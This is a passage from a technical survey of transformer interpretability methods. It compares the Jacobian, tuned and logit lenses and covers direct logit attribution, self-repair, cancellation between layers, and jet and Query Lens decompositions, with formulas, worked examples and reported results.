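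If we ignore normalisation, the score of token $v$ is $u_v \cdot J_\ell x_\ell = (J_\ell^\top u_v)\cdot x_\ell$. The J-lens thus works like a logit lens with a separate set of token directions for each layer. Gurnee and colleagues call these directions, $J_\ell^\top u_v$, the J-lens vectors and also use them as a dictionary for sparse decomposition, which a later section covers.

Estimating $J_\ell$ takes four steps:

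1. Run the model on a prompt and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Pick one coordinate $i$ of the final stream, add up its values over all positions, and compute the gradient of this sum with respect to every stored stream.
3. Average the gradient over positions. The result is row $i$ of the prompt's Jacobian, for all layers at once.
4. Repeat for all $d$ coordinates, then average the matrices over prompts.

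A position can't influence earlier ones, so only terms with $t' \ge t$ contribute to the sum in step 2. For prompts of equal length, summing instead of averaging only scales the matrix by a constant, which the normalisation removes.

Computing the J-lens takes $d$ backward passes per prompt. For a stream of 4,096 entries, 1,000 prompts require about four million passes and ten prompts about 41,000. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. When they varied the number of sequences on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens beat both other lenses with as few as ten, and adding more improved it modestly.

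Taking medians instead of means made little difference, as did freezing the attention patterns or restricting the average to a position's effect only on itself or only on later positions. The Jacobian lens for Sonnet 4.5 measures effects on the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readings.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, improved the J-lens further by fitting it on fewer position pairs. In Qwen3-8B, a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians. For each prompt, they counted the layer-and-position cells where a known intermediate concept appeared in the lens's top ten. Fitting the lens on only the fifth of pairs with the largest Jacobians raised the average count from 18.7 to 22.1. Using only the largest hundredth lowered it to 16.5, so the smaller Jacobians aren't pure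 noise.

### How far the two methods differ

Barez and colleagues describe the tuned lens as correlational, and Gurnee and colleagues contrast it with their own causal method. The mathematics makes this contrast less sharp than it sounds. Let $f(x)$ be the average of the present and future final streams that follow from a vector $x$ at layer $\ell$. A least-squares regression, which finds the linear map with the smallest average squared error, has the slope

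$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(f(x), x)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)^{-1}.$$

Yan and colleagues relate this slope to the average Jacobian through integration by parts, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(x)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,\nabla \log p(x)^\top\big],$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability density of the activations. If $x$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $\nabla\log p(x) = -\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$. Substituting this turns the right-hand side into $\mathrm{Cov}(f(x),x)\,\Sigma^{-1}$, which is exactly $W^*$. For Gaussian activations, then, averaging sensitivities and fitting a regression produce the same matrix.

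Real activations depart from these assumptions in two ways. First, they aren't Gaussian. On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors caused by this and by the curvature of the later layers grow with a layer's distance from the output, which may explain why J-lens readings are poor in early layers. Second, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, the final stream also depends on other positions, whose contents correlate with $x$. A regression attributes part of their influence to $x$, while the Jacobian holds those positions fixed.

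A further method of theirs, the template lens, gives some idea of how much this matters. They had Claude write passages that lead up to a given word $w$ without using it, and averaged the residual stream at the end of these passages to get $\mu_w$. The direction for the word is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over the passages for all words and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. By the identity above, this approximates a J-lens vector using correlations alone. On 50 prompts whose intermediate concept was a single token, the two lenses performed about equally well. The template lens could also display longer words such as "blackmail", for which the J-lens shows only the fragment "black". But it sometimes jumped to the final answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. This is what one would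 expect if a regression picks up the surrounding context along with the vector's own content.

### Head-to-head tests

To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 must compute a known intermediate concept. The sets cover multi-step factual questions, word associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. The intermediate concept is always a single token that is not in the prompt and is not the predicted output.

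An intermediate counts as recovered at $k$ if it appears among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. A lens's score is the area under the curve of the share recovered against $\log k$, and a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, with a small lead over the logit lens for factual questions and associations and a large lead for the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing for associations and poetry. The next token on those prompts is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token outputs little else.

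Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a factual question whose answer is "red" and which requires the model to think of Mars first. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" at about the same depths, but only meaningless fragments before 58 per cent of the way through the network. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent onwards, with "Mars" at lower ranks in some readings.

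The scoring rule favors the J-lens somewhat. It counts an intermediate that appears at any layer, so a lens whose readings change with depth has more chances to find it than one that repeats the same token throughout. This doesn't explain the J-lens's lead over the logit lens, whose readings also change.

Gurnee and colleagues used two interventions to test whether the directions affect the model's output. In the first, they removed the residual stream's component along the intermediate's direction and measured the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. On the factual questions, removing the J-lens direction had roughly twice the effect of removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

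The second intervention exchanges one concept for another. With the J-lens vectors of the two concepts as the columns of a matrix $V$, the coordinates of the stream along them are $c = V^{+}x$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The edited stream is

$$x' = x + V(\tilde c - c),$$

where $\tilde c$ is $c$ with its two entries swapped. The rest of the vector stays the same. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in this way, Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 legs to 6. Across three sizes of model, swaps along J-lens directions produced the expected new answer substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions. Because the J-lens is built from the effects of activations on outputs, some advantage in such tests is unsurprising. But the matrix comes from unrelated text, so nothing guaranteed that its directions would work on these particular questions.

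The lenses ranked differently when the researchers measured agreement with the model's next-token prediction. The tuned lens, which is trained for this, was best at every depth. The J-lens was worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues call this "a feature rather than a defect", since the directions that best predict the answer aren't those that best show how the model reaches it. Because the tests disagree, no single one can rank the lenses.

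Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-lens vectors as a "global workspace", a term from a theory of consciousness for a small shared store that many specialised brain processes can read. According to *J-Space*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache consider the evidence for such a store strong, but point out that the model lacks a body and the brain's recurrent activity. The comparisons between lenses don't depend on this interpretation.

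### What the tuned lens learns in early layers

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, none of the three lenses gave meaningful readings, and their top tokens almost never agreed. Yet the directions that the tuned lens and the logit lens assign to the same token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Gurnee and colleagues traced the difference between these two lenses' readings to the constant $b_\ell$. When they removed it, the KL divergence between the readings fell to nearly zero.

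So in these layers the matrix $A_\ell$ does almost nothing, and the tuned lens's better predictions come from the constant $b_\ell$. The constant can improve predictions on average, much as guessing common words beats guessing at random, but it is the same for every input, so the improvement contains no information about the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens is ignoring its input. This applies only to the correction, because the lens adds $b_\ell$ to $x_\ell$ and the full reading still depends on $x_\ell$. A lower perplexity curve in early layers therefore doesn't show that the lens has extracted anything from the vectors there.

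This result concerns the early layers of one model, and the tuned lens can do more elsewhere. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) applies it to the outputs of single components as a model completes the "best of times" phrase with "worst". The relevant components are readable only in layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but with the tuned lens a unit in layer 3 already promotes "worst" and one in layer 5 decodes to "opposite". A constant cannot produce different words for different components, and "opposite" isn't the model's next word, so this reading doesn't look like a jump to the answer, though it is only one worked example.

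### The GPT-2 replication

An independent replication compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and the J-lens did worse at nearly every layer. The experimenter recorded how highly each lens ranked the token the model would predict next, for 60 new prompts. On GPT-2 small, the logit lens was better at all 11 layers before the last. Its median rank for the predicted token stayed between 1 and 43, while the J-lens's was in the thousands in early layers. On GPT-2 medium, the logit lens was better at 22 of 23 layers, and the remaining layer was practically a tie.

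A coding error is an unlikely explanation. With the identity in place of $J_\ell$, the program reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its gradients matched direct measurements of small changes to the network. The first fit used only 30 sequences, but a second with 150 gave nearly the same result. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each sequence improved the J-lens's median rank, averaged over early layers, from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408, but the logit lens still did far better. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from a similar change on Sonnet 4.5, so the estimate seems more fragile in GPT-2.

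The experimenter also checked whether common words distorted the comparison. Both lenses end with the same normalisation and output matrix, which give each token a fixed bonus regardless of input. This bonus had a 0.66 correlation with the log of the token's frequency. Subtracting it made both lenses look much worse. At the earliest layer, the logit lens's median rank went from 43 to 910 and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992, out of about 50,000 tokens. The logit lens still did better at all 11 layers.

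A later variant shows that good ranks can be misleading. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1 per cent of entries in $J_\ell$ and set the rest to zero, the J-lens had the best ranks at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a lens can achieve good ranks by ranking them highly whatever the input.

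The replication's main result agrees with Gurnee and colleagues, who found the same order on the same kind of test. They claim that the J-lens reveals intermediate concepts, which the replication didn't test for. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the J-lens to study how models recognise danger, likewise warns against reading the lens's output as a prediction of the next token. Part of the J-lens's loss may come from its lack of a constant term. The best linear prediction of the final stream adds the constant $\mathbb{E}[f(x)] - W^*\mu$ to $W^*x$.

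A second measurement in the replication is harder to dismiss. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse on each of the next five tokens by 8 to 9 nats, even though it averages over effects on later positions and might be expected to do better on tokens further ahead. (A gap of 8 nats is a factor of about 3,000 in probability.) On GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the first token to 7.3 for the fifth. However, the words that follow in ordinary text are mostly not the concepts a vector makes available for later use, and a lens can rank such a concept highly while giving poor probabilities for the text as a whole. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. A direct test of the original claim would repeat the search for intermediates on small models, using questions those models can answer.

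Other independent results are mixed. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for words that the Italian model Minerva-7B left out of its answers. The J-lens found them on more prompts than the logit lens at every depth, but the margins were small, such as 25 prompts to 21 in the later middle layers. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) used both lenses on language models fitted with an adapter that converts images into vectors. In a model with 743 billion parameters, the J-lens distinguished dogs from cats starting at the first layer, while the logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50. In three Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the J-lens signal was weak, and the logit lens worked better in late layers. A later section covers *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which applies J-lens readings to fine-tuned models.

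### Pushing an answer and swapping a fact

If J-lens directions have larger causal effects, they should be the better choice for editing a model's activations. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, found that this depends on the edit. They tested two kinds of edit on Gemma-3-4B-it, a chat model with 34 layers. The first pushes the stream towards a word $w$:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\|x\|\,\hat d_w ,$$

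where $\hat d_w$ is the word's direction under the chosen lens, scaled to length 1. The second swaps an old word $o$ for a new word $n$:

$$x' = x - (x\cdot \hat d_o)\,\hat d_o + s\,|x\cdot \hat d_o|\,\hat d_n .$$

Each prompt contains five worked examples of a task and ends with a new item, such as "France" when the task is to name capitals. A push acts on the last token and succeeds if the chosen word becomes the top prediction. A swap acts on the token "France", replaces it with, for example, "Japan", and succeeds if the model then answers "Tokyo". To set an upper limit, the researchers copied the whole vector from a prompt that contained "Japan". The pushes used $\alpha = 1$, and the swaps used $s = 2$.

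| Task | Push reaches 90% success, logit-lens direction | Push reaches 90% success, J-lens direction | Swap along J-lens direction | Copying the whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | layer 7 | layer 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | layer 6 | layer 30 | 45% | 95% |
| Word to antonym | layer 7 | layer 22 | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | layer 8 | layer 27 | 1% | 88% |

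The logit-lens direction worked about 15 to 24 layers earlier than the J-lens direction for pushing an answer, but the J-lens direction was much better for swapping a fact. At the layers where the J-lens direction succeeded 73 and 45 per cent of the time, the logit-lens direction succeeded 2 and 16 per cent of the time, respectively.

The two directions for the same word differ a great deal, with an average cosine of 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.31 at layer 20, reaching 0.79 only at layer 33. Zahedi and colleagues explain the results by what each direction represents. The logit-lens direction is the word in the form that the output matrix scores. It passes almost unchanged to the output when added to the last token's residual stream, because later layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it. The J-lens direction is what later layers usually turn into the word, so it works as an input to further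 computation, and little computation remains at the last token.

The size of the edits probably matters too. A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, and these pushes were as long as the stream vector. The successful swaps moved the vector by only 1 to 5 per cent of its length, which is much closer to the range where the J-lens should hold.

In their survey, Barez and colleagues recommend J-lens vectors for interventions and treat the logit lens mainly as a decoding tool. The pushes are evidence against this division, but they don't conflict with the swap results of Gurnee and colleagues, who also exchanged intermediate concepts and let the model compute the answer.

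Both directions failed on antonyms and translations, although copying the whole vector worked at least 80 per cent of the time, so the vector contained the word's information, but not along its J-lens direction. At layer 4 the J-lens ranked these words only about 200th at their own token, whereas it ranked country names first or second from layer 1. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank worse. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, since a name has much the same effect in every context, while the effects of a word like "flat", with 24 senses, vary by context and partly cancel out. Averaging removes the influence of a single prompt, but it therefore also makes the lens less sensitive to ambiguous words. These results come from one model, with 25 to 100 items per task.

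The J-lens's advantage in reading was largest on two-step questions, such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city's token, the state first appeared in the J-lens's top five at a median of layer 7, compared with layer 22 for the logit lens. Replacing "Texas" with "California" at that token, and making similar swaps for other cities, led the model to answer with the new state's capital in 92 per cent of 40 pairs. "Texas" was also readable at the last token from layer 23, but swaps there produced the new capital in at most 8 per cent of pairs. On the Dallas question, the model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento" after the swap at the last token.

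## Attributing an output to single components

The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so researchers can split any logit into one contribution per component. This is called direct logit attribution.

Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be all the terms in the final stream at the last position: the embedding, every head output and every MLP output. If $\sigma$ keeps the value it had in the actual run, the logit of token $v$ is

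$$z_v = \frac{u_v\cdot G\,(c_1+\dots+c_n)}{\sigma} = \sum_k \frac{u_v\cdot G\,c_k}{\sigma}.$$

Each term on the right is one component's contribution. To find out why the model prefers $v$ to another token $w$, researchers use the difference between the two token directions:

$$D_k = \frac{(u_v-u_w)\cdot G\,c_k}{\sigma}.$$

The contributions $D_k$ add up to $z_v - z_w$, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels. In models with LayerNorm, the subtraction of the mean is linear, so researchers can merge it into the output matrix, as Ferrando and colleagues explain. LayerNorm's learned constant adds a fixed amount to each logit that belongs to no component.

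One run of the model gives every contribution, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each component.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has three components, a stream of two numbers, and a gain of 1. The components output $a=(3,0)$, $b=(-1,1)$ and $c=(1,1)$, and the two tokens have directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The outputs add up to $(3,2)$, whose root mean square is $\sqrt{(9+4)/2}\approx 2.55$.

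| Component | Output | First token's logit | Second token's logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $(3,0)$ | 1.18 | 0 | 1.18 |
| $b$ | $(-1,1)$ | −0.39 | 0.39 | −0.78 |
| $c$ | $(1,1)$ | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Sum | $(3,2)$ | 1.18 | 0.78 | 0.39 |

A logit difference of 0.39 makes the first token about 1.5 times as probable as the second. Component $a$ increases this difference and component $b$ reduces it.

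Without $b$, the stream is $(4,1)$, its root mean square is 2.92, and the model would produce a difference of $3/2.92\approx 1.03$, rather than the 1.18 we get by subtracting $b$'s contribution of −0.78. The effect of the changed scale is clearer with $c$. It contributes zero to the difference, yet removing it lowers the root mean square to 1.58 and raises the difference to 0.63.

In a real model most components are a much smaller part of the stream, so removing one usually changes $\sigma$ less than it does here. The change in the final scale can still matter, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* identifies it as one source of self-repair. When removing a component shortens the final vector, the divisor shrinks and the contributions of all the other components grow.

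### Splitting a head by source token

A head output is itself a sum over the positions that the head attends to, so its contribution splits further. The part that comes from position $j$ is

$$D_{h,j} = \frac{A_{ij}\,(u_v-u_w)\cdot G\,W_O W_V\,x_j}{\sigma}.$$

Token $j$'s contribution to a head's preference for $v$ over $w$ is the product of two factors: the attention weight on $j$, and the amount by which the head would favour $v$ over $w$ if it attended only to $j$. Attention weights alone can therefore mislead. A token with a weight of 0.7 and a second factor of 0.1 contributes 0.07, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a second factor of 3 contributes 0.3.

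Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, used this split on prompts where the system and user instructions conflict, such as a system instruction to answer in English and a user instruction to answer in French. They looked for heads in which the user's instruction contributes more to the first output token than the system's. In those heads, they scaled up the value vectors at the system instruction and scaled down those at the user's instruction. On one set of conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction 6.8 per cent of the time before the change and 83.5 per cent after it. The accuracies alone don't show how much of the gain depends on picking those heads, since the same scaling might also help in other heads.

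By the middle layers, the vector at a position contains more than the token at that position. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) make this point in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* about an eight-layer transformer they trained to solve Sudoku. Its vocabulary has 729 move tokens, one for each digit in each cell. Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one row, column or box, or to a group of them. Direct logit attribution shows that these heads lower the logits of digits already present in the parts of the grid they attend to and raise the logits of missing ones. This interpretation is easy to believe because it matches the rules of Sudoku, but it covers only what the heads add directly to the output.

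### Why contributions add up in logits and not in probabilities

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens with equal logits, so each has a probability of 50 per cent. Two components then each add 2 to the first token's logit. Either one alone would raise its probability to 88 per cent, a gain of 38 points, but together they raise it to 98 per cent, a gain of 48. The individual gains therefore add up to 76 points, 28 more than the actual gain. Adding the components one after another gives the right total, but it credits the first component with 38 points and the second with 10, although both add the same amount to the logit.

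Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *TPA* when they wanted to split a token's probability among its sources. They were trying to detect unsupported statements in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents found by a search. They first decode the stream before and after every attention and MLP block and record the change in the token's probability. These changes, plus separate terms for the starting vector and the final normalisation, add up exactly to the final probability. Each block's share depends on its place in the sequence of blocks, as in the example above.

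The heads within a block run in parallel, so there is no sequence to follow. Lu and colleagues compute each head's contribution $\Delta z_h$ to the token's logit and divide the block's change in probability accordingly:

$$\Delta P_h = \Delta P_{\text{att}}\;\frac{e^{\Delta z_h}}{\sum_j e^{\Delta z_j}} .$$

This is justified by a first-order approximation, in which small changes in the logit cause proportional changes in the probability. The formula uses exponentials because plain proportional shares would be unstable when the head contributions nearly cancel.

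The shares always sum to the block's change in probability, but they can have the wrong sign. If two heads contribute +1 and −1 to a token's logit and the block raises the token's probability by 10 points, the heads get 8.8 and 1.2 points, so the head that lowered the logit gets a share of the rise. If the probability instead falls by 10 points, because the heads raised rival tokens' logits even more, the head that raised the token's logit gets 8.8 points of the fall. This may do little harm in a detector, which learns from labelled examples what each pattern of shares indicates. The detector outperformed earlier ones on models from several families. Logits and logit differences are safer for explaining what a head does.

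Lu and colleagues also divide each head's share among the sources by attention weight alone, without the second factor in the formula for $D_{h,j}$. A heavily attended passage therefore gets a large share even if the head writes nothing relevant from it.

### Contributions that later components erase

When one component cancels another's positive contribution, it gets a negative contribution of its own, so the total stays exact. But a reader who looks only at the component being cancelled will overrate it.

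Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, documented such a case in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers and a stream of 512 entries. To follow a head output $b$ through the network, they measured how much of it remains in a later stream $x$:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x,b)=\frac{x\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the eight heads in the third layer write in the opposite direction to the first-layer head, and together they remove about 91 per cent of its output.

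The six heads do this in response to the first head. When Janiak and colleagues removed the first head's output from only the value inputs of the six heads, the ratio after the third layer's attention was 0.91. They then compared the heads' contributions to the difference between the model's two top tokens. When the first head appeared to shift this difference towards one token, the six heads tended to shift it the other way by about 61 per cent as much (correlation −0.70).

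The researchers also built four prompts designed to fool the method. One ends "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly predicts "bottom". Direct logit attribution gives the first-layer head a sizeable contribution to "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers fed that head unrelated text, its contribution hardly changed, so it cannot have come from the content of the prompt. The contributions of four other high-scoring heads changed a great deal under the same test. The researchers had picked "bottom" and three other tokens because the head's output always points towards them, so the prompts show how the method can fail but not how often it does. They recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, since a constant contribution then tends to average out, and adding activation patching.

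One head in a tiny model is limited evidence, but *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker, far more widespread form of cancellation in full-sized models. It measures the cosine between the outputs of neighbouring layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, this cosine was typically between −0.15 and −0.3, mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers. For random vectors with 4,096 entries, the cosine would rarely differ from zero by more than 0.03. The outputs of layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

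If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of what the first wrote, compared with nine-tenths for the head in GELU-4L. Neighbouring layers don't show this pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so attributions checked on GPT-2 may not carry over to the other families. The pattern develops during training and isn't built into the architecture. In OLMo 7B, which has public training checkpoints, it was absent after 5 per cent of training and visible after 21 per cent.

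Patrawala and colleagues also varied the strength of one layer's output as the next layer received it. The next layer's opposition to the output increased almost linearly with that strength. To see which parts of the output the next layer removes, they used that layer's Jacobian $J$. A small change $\Delta$ to the layer's input leaves the layer as $(I+J)\Delta$, so a direction with $J\Delta=-\Delta$ disappears. In 50 cases with strong cancellation, they took the 50 directions that were largest in the earlier layer's output and found the corresponding eigenvalues of the symmetric part of $J$. These clustered near −1 and near 0.5, so the next layer removes some directions and strengthens others. However, the 50 directions hold only slightly more than 15 per cent of the output's variance.

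Their explanation, which they did not test, is that a layer adds several candidates and the next layer, which has more context, removes the wrong ones. Whatever the reason, a single layer's contribution in these models includes material that the next layer removes.

### Components that take over after a removal

Ablation seems to offer a way round this problem, but a small loss after a removal can have two quite different causes. McGrath and colleagues illustrate them with a toy model in which a first component writes an amount and a second one reacts to it. With an amount of 3, the contributions to the output are:

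| | First component | Second component | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, normal run | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure, first component removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, normal run | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Self-repair, first component removed | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Removing the first component leaves the output unchanged under both erasure and self-repair. Under erasure, ablation correctly shows that the component makes no difference, and its direct contribution is misleading. Under self-repair, the direct contribution correctly describes the normal run, and ablation makes the component look inactive because the second component compensates for its removal. The total effect alone can't distinguish the two cases, but comparing the second component's contributions before and after the removal can.

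McGrath and colleagues made this comparison throughout their 7-billion-parameter model. They replaced one layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts and recomputed the direct contributions of all later layers. Both patterns appeared. In one example, when they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the predicted token. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that token's logit, lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, where the responses were strongest, the two effects together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. For attention layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed contribution explained 92 per cent of the variation in the response.

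An earlier study of GPT-2 small found backup heads that take over when others fail, and suggested dropout as the cause. Dropout switches off parts of a network at random during training, which could favor networks with backup components. But McGrath and colleagues found backup behavior in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They suggest that training itself may occasionally break components and so favor backups, but they call this conjecture.

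The measurements cover whole layers and short factual prompts. In the middle layers of the kind of model tested, a component's ablation score may be less than half of what it contributes in a normal run, so ranking heads by ablation alone could be misleading.

### Heads that act through later heads

When an early head works mainly through later ones, its direct contribution can even have the opposite sign to its total effect. Suppose an early head writes $(0,1)$ into the two-number stream used above. Leaving normalisation aside, this contributes −1 to the difference between the first and second tokens. A later head attends to that position with a weight of 1, and its matrix $W_O W_V$ turns $(0,1)$ into $(4,0)$, which contributes +4. In total, the early head's output raises the difference by 3, but direct logit attribution assigns −1 to the early head and +4 to the later one.

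With fixed attention weights, the calculation can be extended along the path. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the matrices of two successive heads, each multiplied by its attention weight, the logits are

$$W_U\,(I+M_2)(I+M_1)\,x = W_U x + W_U M_1 x + W_U M_2 x + W_U M_2 M_1 x .$$

Direct logit attribution for the first head covers only $W_U M_1 x$. The last term comes from the route through both heads, which Ferrando and colleagues call a virtual attention head.

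*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates small transformers into a programming language, argues that if a component acts mainly through a later head, a correct reading must multiply its output by that head's matrix before applying $W_U$. Applying $W_U$ directly reads a side effect and can produce an illusory interpretation, and many studies have accepted such readings merely because the words looked plausible. Some components also change where a later head attends by affecting its attention scores, and their outputs may not contain a meaningful list of words.

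The objection is strongest for early layers. A head in the last layer can affect the output indirectly only through the final MLP layer, so its direct contribution accounts for most of its effect.

### Including the indirect paths

The simplest attempt to include them is to train a lens on each head. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes Attention Lens as learning a linear map for each head that turns its internal vector (128 numbers in the model tested) into a vector with the same dimension as the residual stream. This map replaces the head's output matrix $W_O$, so it can produce directions that the head never writes. The resulting words may therefore show what one could predict from the head's activity instead of what the head does.

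*Counting Circuits* proposes HeadLens to avoid this. Like the tuned lens, it trains one map per layer, but on the combined output of all the layer's heads. To decode a single head, it sets the others to zero, passes the head through its real output matrix, and applies the layer's map. This bases the reading on what the head writes, though the map was not trained on single heads. Both lenses can still show the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

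Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, take a route that needs no training data. A jet is a Taylor series cut off after a few terms, so the first-order jet of a function $f$ at $x_0$ is $f(x_0)+Df(x_0)(x-x_0)$. Let $\mathrm{Dec}(x)=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x)$ be the model's last steps. The logit lens is then the zeroth-order jet at $x_\ell$, with everything after the first term missing. The first-order version is

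$$\mathrm{Dec}(x_\ell) + D\mathrm{Dec}(x_\ell)\,(x_L - x_\ell).$$

On GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the plain logit lens fails, higher-order versions gave more meaningful words, and their logits were closer to the model's own. Some of that closeness comes from the formula, which contains the final stream $x_L$ and would reproduce the output exactly at every layer without the normalisation. A better match at layer 5 is therefore weak evidence about what layer 5 contains.

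A more ambitious use of jets splits the blocks themselves. The second block receives $x_0+x_1$, the embedding plus the first block's output. Chen and colleagues approximate its response as a weighted sum of two jets, one centred on each input, which separates the path through the second block alone from the path through both. Repeating this for $L$ blocks gives $2^L$ paths, over four billion for a network with 32 blocks, plus a remainder for the approximation error. The split isn't unique, because the user chooses the weights and the order. Raising the order doesn't generally make the remainder vanish.

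Selected short paths can still be informative. Chen and colleagues ran the whole vocabulary through the paths for individual MLP layers, found layers that add particular word endings, and checked these findings by removing the layers. In Llama-2-7B, removing the layer they number 6 lowered the logit of "-ing" by 14.6, while removing an apparent "-ing" layer in OLMo-7B lowered it by only 0.6.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, include the later layers through their Jacobians. They study the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few of many learned directions. For a feature with direction $f$ at layer $\ell$, the score of token $v$ is

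$$s_v = u_v\cdot\Big[\prod_{k>\ell}\big(I+J_k^{\text{MLP}}\big)\big(I+J_k^{\text{att}}\big)\Big] f ,$$

where the two Jacobians describe how the MLP and attention blocks of layer $k$ respond to a small change. Multiplying out the product gives one term for every route to the output. The identity term is the direct effect, the only one that the logit lens keeps. The formula also handles erasure, because a block that removes $f$ completely has $Jf=-f$, and the product is then zero. Nothing in it is specific to autoencoders, so a head output could take the place of $f$.

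To test the scores, Lee and colleagues artificially activated each feature after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and noted the 25 tokens whose ranks rose most. The table shows the percentage of these tokens that were also in each method's top 25.

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1 | 5.4 | 10.6 |
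| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 8.1 | 9.4 |

Query Lens came first on every model, though for the last two its 95 per cent interval overlaps with the logit lens's. Its lead was larger for features further from the output, as expected if indirect effects build up over layers. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first layer, the logit lens gave mostly unrelated fragments, while Query Lens gave "forestry", "deforestation" and "forests". A second version, which traces a feature back to the input, was much better at naming the tokens that activate the feature, scoring 39 per cent on GPT-2 small against 12 per cent for the better of two logit-lens versions.

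Even at its best score for outputs, Query Lens found fewer than 4 of the 25 tokens. The linear approximation is probably not the main reason. Lee and colleagues also set a feature to a new value in a real run and recorded how the logits changed. This test involves no approximation, but it never scored higher than Query Lens. Both methods work from a reference input, and a feature's indirect effects depend on what else is in the text, which the J-lens averages away.

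## Statistics of lens readings over many inputs

A lens reading from one prompt may reflect a quirk of that prompt's wording, so researchers usually pool readings over hundreds or thousands of prompts. They reduce each reading to one number and combine the numbers, often into a depth profile, which is a curve with one pooled value per layer. The shape of that curve depends on which number they pool, which lens they use and what they compare the result with.

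### What to average

Suppose token A has a probability of 50 per cent on one of ten prompts and 0.01 per cent on the other nine, while token B has 2 per cent on all ten.

| Summary over the ten prompts | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Mean log-probability, converted back | 0.02% | 2.0% |
| Share of prompts above 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Share of prompts above 1% | 10% | 100% |

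A few prompts with high probabilities dominate the mean probability, and a few with very low probabilities dominate the mean log-probability. Outliers also distort mean ranks. If a token ranks 40,000th on one of a hundred prompts, that prompt alone adds 400 to the mean, so medians or logarithms of ranks are safer.

Averaging the entropies of lens readings can give a different result from averaging the readings first and then taking the entropy. If a lens assigns probability 1 to "red" on one prompt and to "blue" on the next, the average entropy is zero, but the entropy of the averaged distribution is one bit. The difference measures how much the readings vary with the input, and it is zero when the lens gives the same reading every time.

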